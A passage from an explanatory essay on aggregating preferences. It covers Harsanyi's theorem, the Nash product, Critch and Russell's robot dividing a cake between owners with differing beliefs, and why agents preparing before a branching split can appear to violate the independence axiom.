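| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 5 | 6 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Boston ranks above Atlanta on its own, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed with the same chance of California. Someone who adds Alice's and Bob's utilities with equal weights prefers Boston both times, by 4 to 3 and then by 6.4 to 6.2.

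If the offer falls through, a dealer could try to charge the couple a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant says they would refuse. They still take into account how well Bob would have done in California, so they choose updatelessly.

One reader found this an odd kind of fairness. If the offer falls through, the plan sends Bob to the city he likes least, when it would seem more natural to compensate him for his bad luck. Garrabrant's calculation treats the Bob who might have gone to California and the Bob who must now go to Atlanta as one person with one claim. That is reasonable while the couple are planning, but harder to defend to Bob afterwards. It would be no easier to defend if a quantum event had decided the offer, because having a successor in California wouldn't improve Bob's life in Atlanta.

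Another reader suggested a form of insurance in which the couple would agree to go to Boston if the offer fell through, and Bob would compensate Alice, leaving both better off than if they had gone to Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and compensate each other. He assumes that where they spend their lives is too important for such payments. A and B are in a similar position, because they can't pay each other after the fork.

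### In defence of the weighted sum

People who accept Harsanyi's theorem often say that the weighted sum of individual utilities already accounts for whatever matters about equality. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay about designing an AI to serve all of humanity, argues that equality is good only because people are risk-averse, and that individual utilities already reflect that aversion. Adding a separate term for equality could lead the AI to choose something everyone rejects.

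Mongin and Pivato give an example of this. In one prospect, a fair coin decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9, so each expects 45. In another, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25, so each expects 44.5. A planner who likes equality might value each outcome by adding the square roots of the two amounts, which gives 9 + 3 = 12 for the first prospect and 8 + 5 = 13 for the second. She satisfies independence and chooses the second prospect, though both people prefer the first.

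This is a good objection to multiplying utilities first and then averaging, but it doesn't apply to the Nash product of expected utilities. That product rises whenever one person's expected utility rises and the other's doesn't fall, as long as both are above zero. The product is higher for the first prospect, at 45² against 44.5². By Harsanyi's theorem, a group that wants to be sensitive to equality in a way no weighted sum can match has to give up either independence or the Pareto principle, and Garrabrant gives up independence.

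A better defence of the weighted sum is that its choices don't change once the coin lands. Suppose that on heads two agents can choose (10, 1) or (3, 4), and on tails they can choose (1, 10) or (4, 3). If they wait for the result and then apply the Nash product, they choose (3, 4) or (4, 3), since a product of 12 is more than 10. Before the toss, each expects 3.5 from this policy, but would expect 5.5 if they planned on (10, 1) and (1, 10). So a fair-minded pair who judge afresh after each toss follow a policy that both of them think is worse. With equal fixed weights they would choose the better policy before or after the toss, because a sum of 11 is more than 7.

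The pair can avoid this by applying the product once, before the toss, and sticking to the result. In this example, they could adopt equal weights and maximise the sum from then on. More generally, Critch's result implies that a plan on the outer edge of what they can achieve maximises some weighted sum, so they can use a fair rule to set the weights and then keep them. They violate independence when they compare possible deals, but after agreeing on one they can behave like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

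Weighting two systems' utilities may not be enough to produce a deal both accept, as an example from Dai shows. One AI system wants at least 60% of the accessible universe to be paperclips, another wants at least 60% to be staples, and neither gets any utility from a smaller share. Suppose they consider building a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities. It would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 51% and 49%, so the system with the less likely goal would refuse. Changing the weights until the goals tie would only make the successor indifferent between them. Both systems might accept a successor that chose between the goals by a fair coin toss, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

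One reader proposed tossing a coin that both systems trust, then building a successor with the winner's utility function. The successor satisfies independence, but no fixed weighted sum of the two systems' utility functions would strictly favour the agreement to build it.

### Traders who disagree about what will happen

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people share the same probabilities, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what changes when they don't. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

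If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that uses fixed weights after seeing the cake can't follow this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds, it halves the cake whatever the colour. Outside that range it favours the same person every time. To do as well as possible for both of them, it has to maximise

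w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where o is everything the robot has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability that Alice gave those observations beforehand, given what the robot did, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility Alice would now expect. The second term is the same for Bob. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the balance to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving her all of it then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10.

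The person who predicted better therefore gets more influence over what the robot tries to achieve, as well as over what it believes. Critch accepts that this is counterintuitive, but his theorem requires it of every Pareto-optimal policy. He illustrates this with a hidden coin that determines both how the world works and whose goals are the right ones. If the coin landed heads, Alice's beliefs are correct and the robot ought to serve her; if it landed tails, the same is true of Bob. A robot that sees a red cake becomes more confident that the coin landed heads. The coin is fictional, but a robot that maximised expected utility as if the coin were real would do what the theorem requires.

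Despite the shifting weights, this robot satisfies the sure-thing principle. Before it sees anything, it ranks whole policies by w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. This sum has a separate term for each colour, so anything two policies have in common when the cake is green cancels out. But the robot has no fixed ranking of prizes, because it prefers "Alice gets the cake" to "Bob gets the cake" if the cake is red and the reverse if it is green. Some of Savage's other axioms rule this out. Mongin and Pivato give a version of a result that Mongin proved in 1995. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, no group ranking can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and also respect the Pareto principle.

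The same rule explains why, in Treutlein's model, agents who each gave their own fork a probability of 75% could both gain from trade only if the advantage was more than threefold. In A's fork, A has turned out to be the better predictor, because A gave that fork 75% and B gave it 25%. If they started with equal weights, A's interests now count three times as much as B's, so making 3 units for B is no better than making 1 for A.

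Bets like Alice and Bob's may not deserve respect. They agree on the policy only because they disagree about the cake, and they can't both be right to be 90% sure. Mongin and Pivato call this spurious unanimity, and think that a planner acting for other people shouldn't defer to it. The objection is weaker when Alice and Bob make the deal themselves, because both would sign it. But one of them will lose the bet, and Critch and Russell note that a deal like this depends on the parties' willingness to uphold it afterwards.

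Betting is also a poor response to a disagreement caused by different evidence. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, two people first give three states probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One then learns that the third state is false and becomes 96% sure of the first. The other learns that the first state is false and becomes 96% sure of the third. They could make a bet that looks excellent to both, but if they shared what they had learned, they would know that the second state is true.

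Critch assumes that the parties have already discussed their evidence and beliefs, so that each knows what the other believes and neither wants to change its mind. Agents in separate branches can't talk to each other, so they would have to work out each other's evidence as well as each other's beliefs.

### Preparing before the split

Traders can also seem to violate independence even if they agree on the probabilities and don't care about fairness. Suppose a founder has to equip an estate before a fork, and will leave it to whichever of A and B develops. A shipyard would be worth 10 to her if A develops and nothing if B does. An observatory would be worth 9 if B develops and nothing if A does.

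| What she expects | Value with a shipyard | Value with an observatory | Best she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B for certain | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Either, with equal probability | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

She prefers a future with A, worth 10, to a future with B, worth 9. Mixing each future with an even chance of B turns the first into an even fork between A and B, worth 5, and leaves the second unchanged, worth 9. She now prefers the second, which violates independence.

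However, the founder is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Her basic preferences are about complete outcomes, such as "a shipyard, and A develops", and they satisfy the axiom. For any particular way of equipping the estate, the value of a fork is linear in the probabilities. The reversal appears only in her induced preferences, which rank forks by the best she can achieve after preparing for them. She has to choose between preparing for A and preparing for B when the fork is even.

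The economist Jan Mossin pointed out this effect in 1969, and Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser analysed it further in 1972. They studied people who have to decide how much to spend before they know how much money they will have. Such people may seem to violate expected-utility theory when they choose between gambles on income, even though their preferences about what they consume, and when, satisfy it.

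If the founder could learn who would develop before equipping the estate, the even fork would be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 = 9.5. She should therefore pay up to 4.5 to find out early. On the many-worlds interpretation, with branches of equal weight, there is nothing to find out, because both A and B will develop and each will inherit the same equipment. She would instead have to pay for a way to equip the two branches differently after the split.

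Acausal trade requires research, which is a preparation of this kind. The time an agent spends before the split learning what one possible partner wants doesn't help it trade with a different partner. Two agents who use fixed weights could therefore still prefer one partner to another, but reverse that preference when there is a chance of a third.

An outside observer can sometimes tell whether a violation of independence comes from the need to prepare or from a concern for fairness. Preparing can make an even mixture worth less than the average of its two parts, as it does for the founder, but never more. So if a pair of agents would rather toss a coin than accept either result for certain, the need to prepare cannot be the reason.
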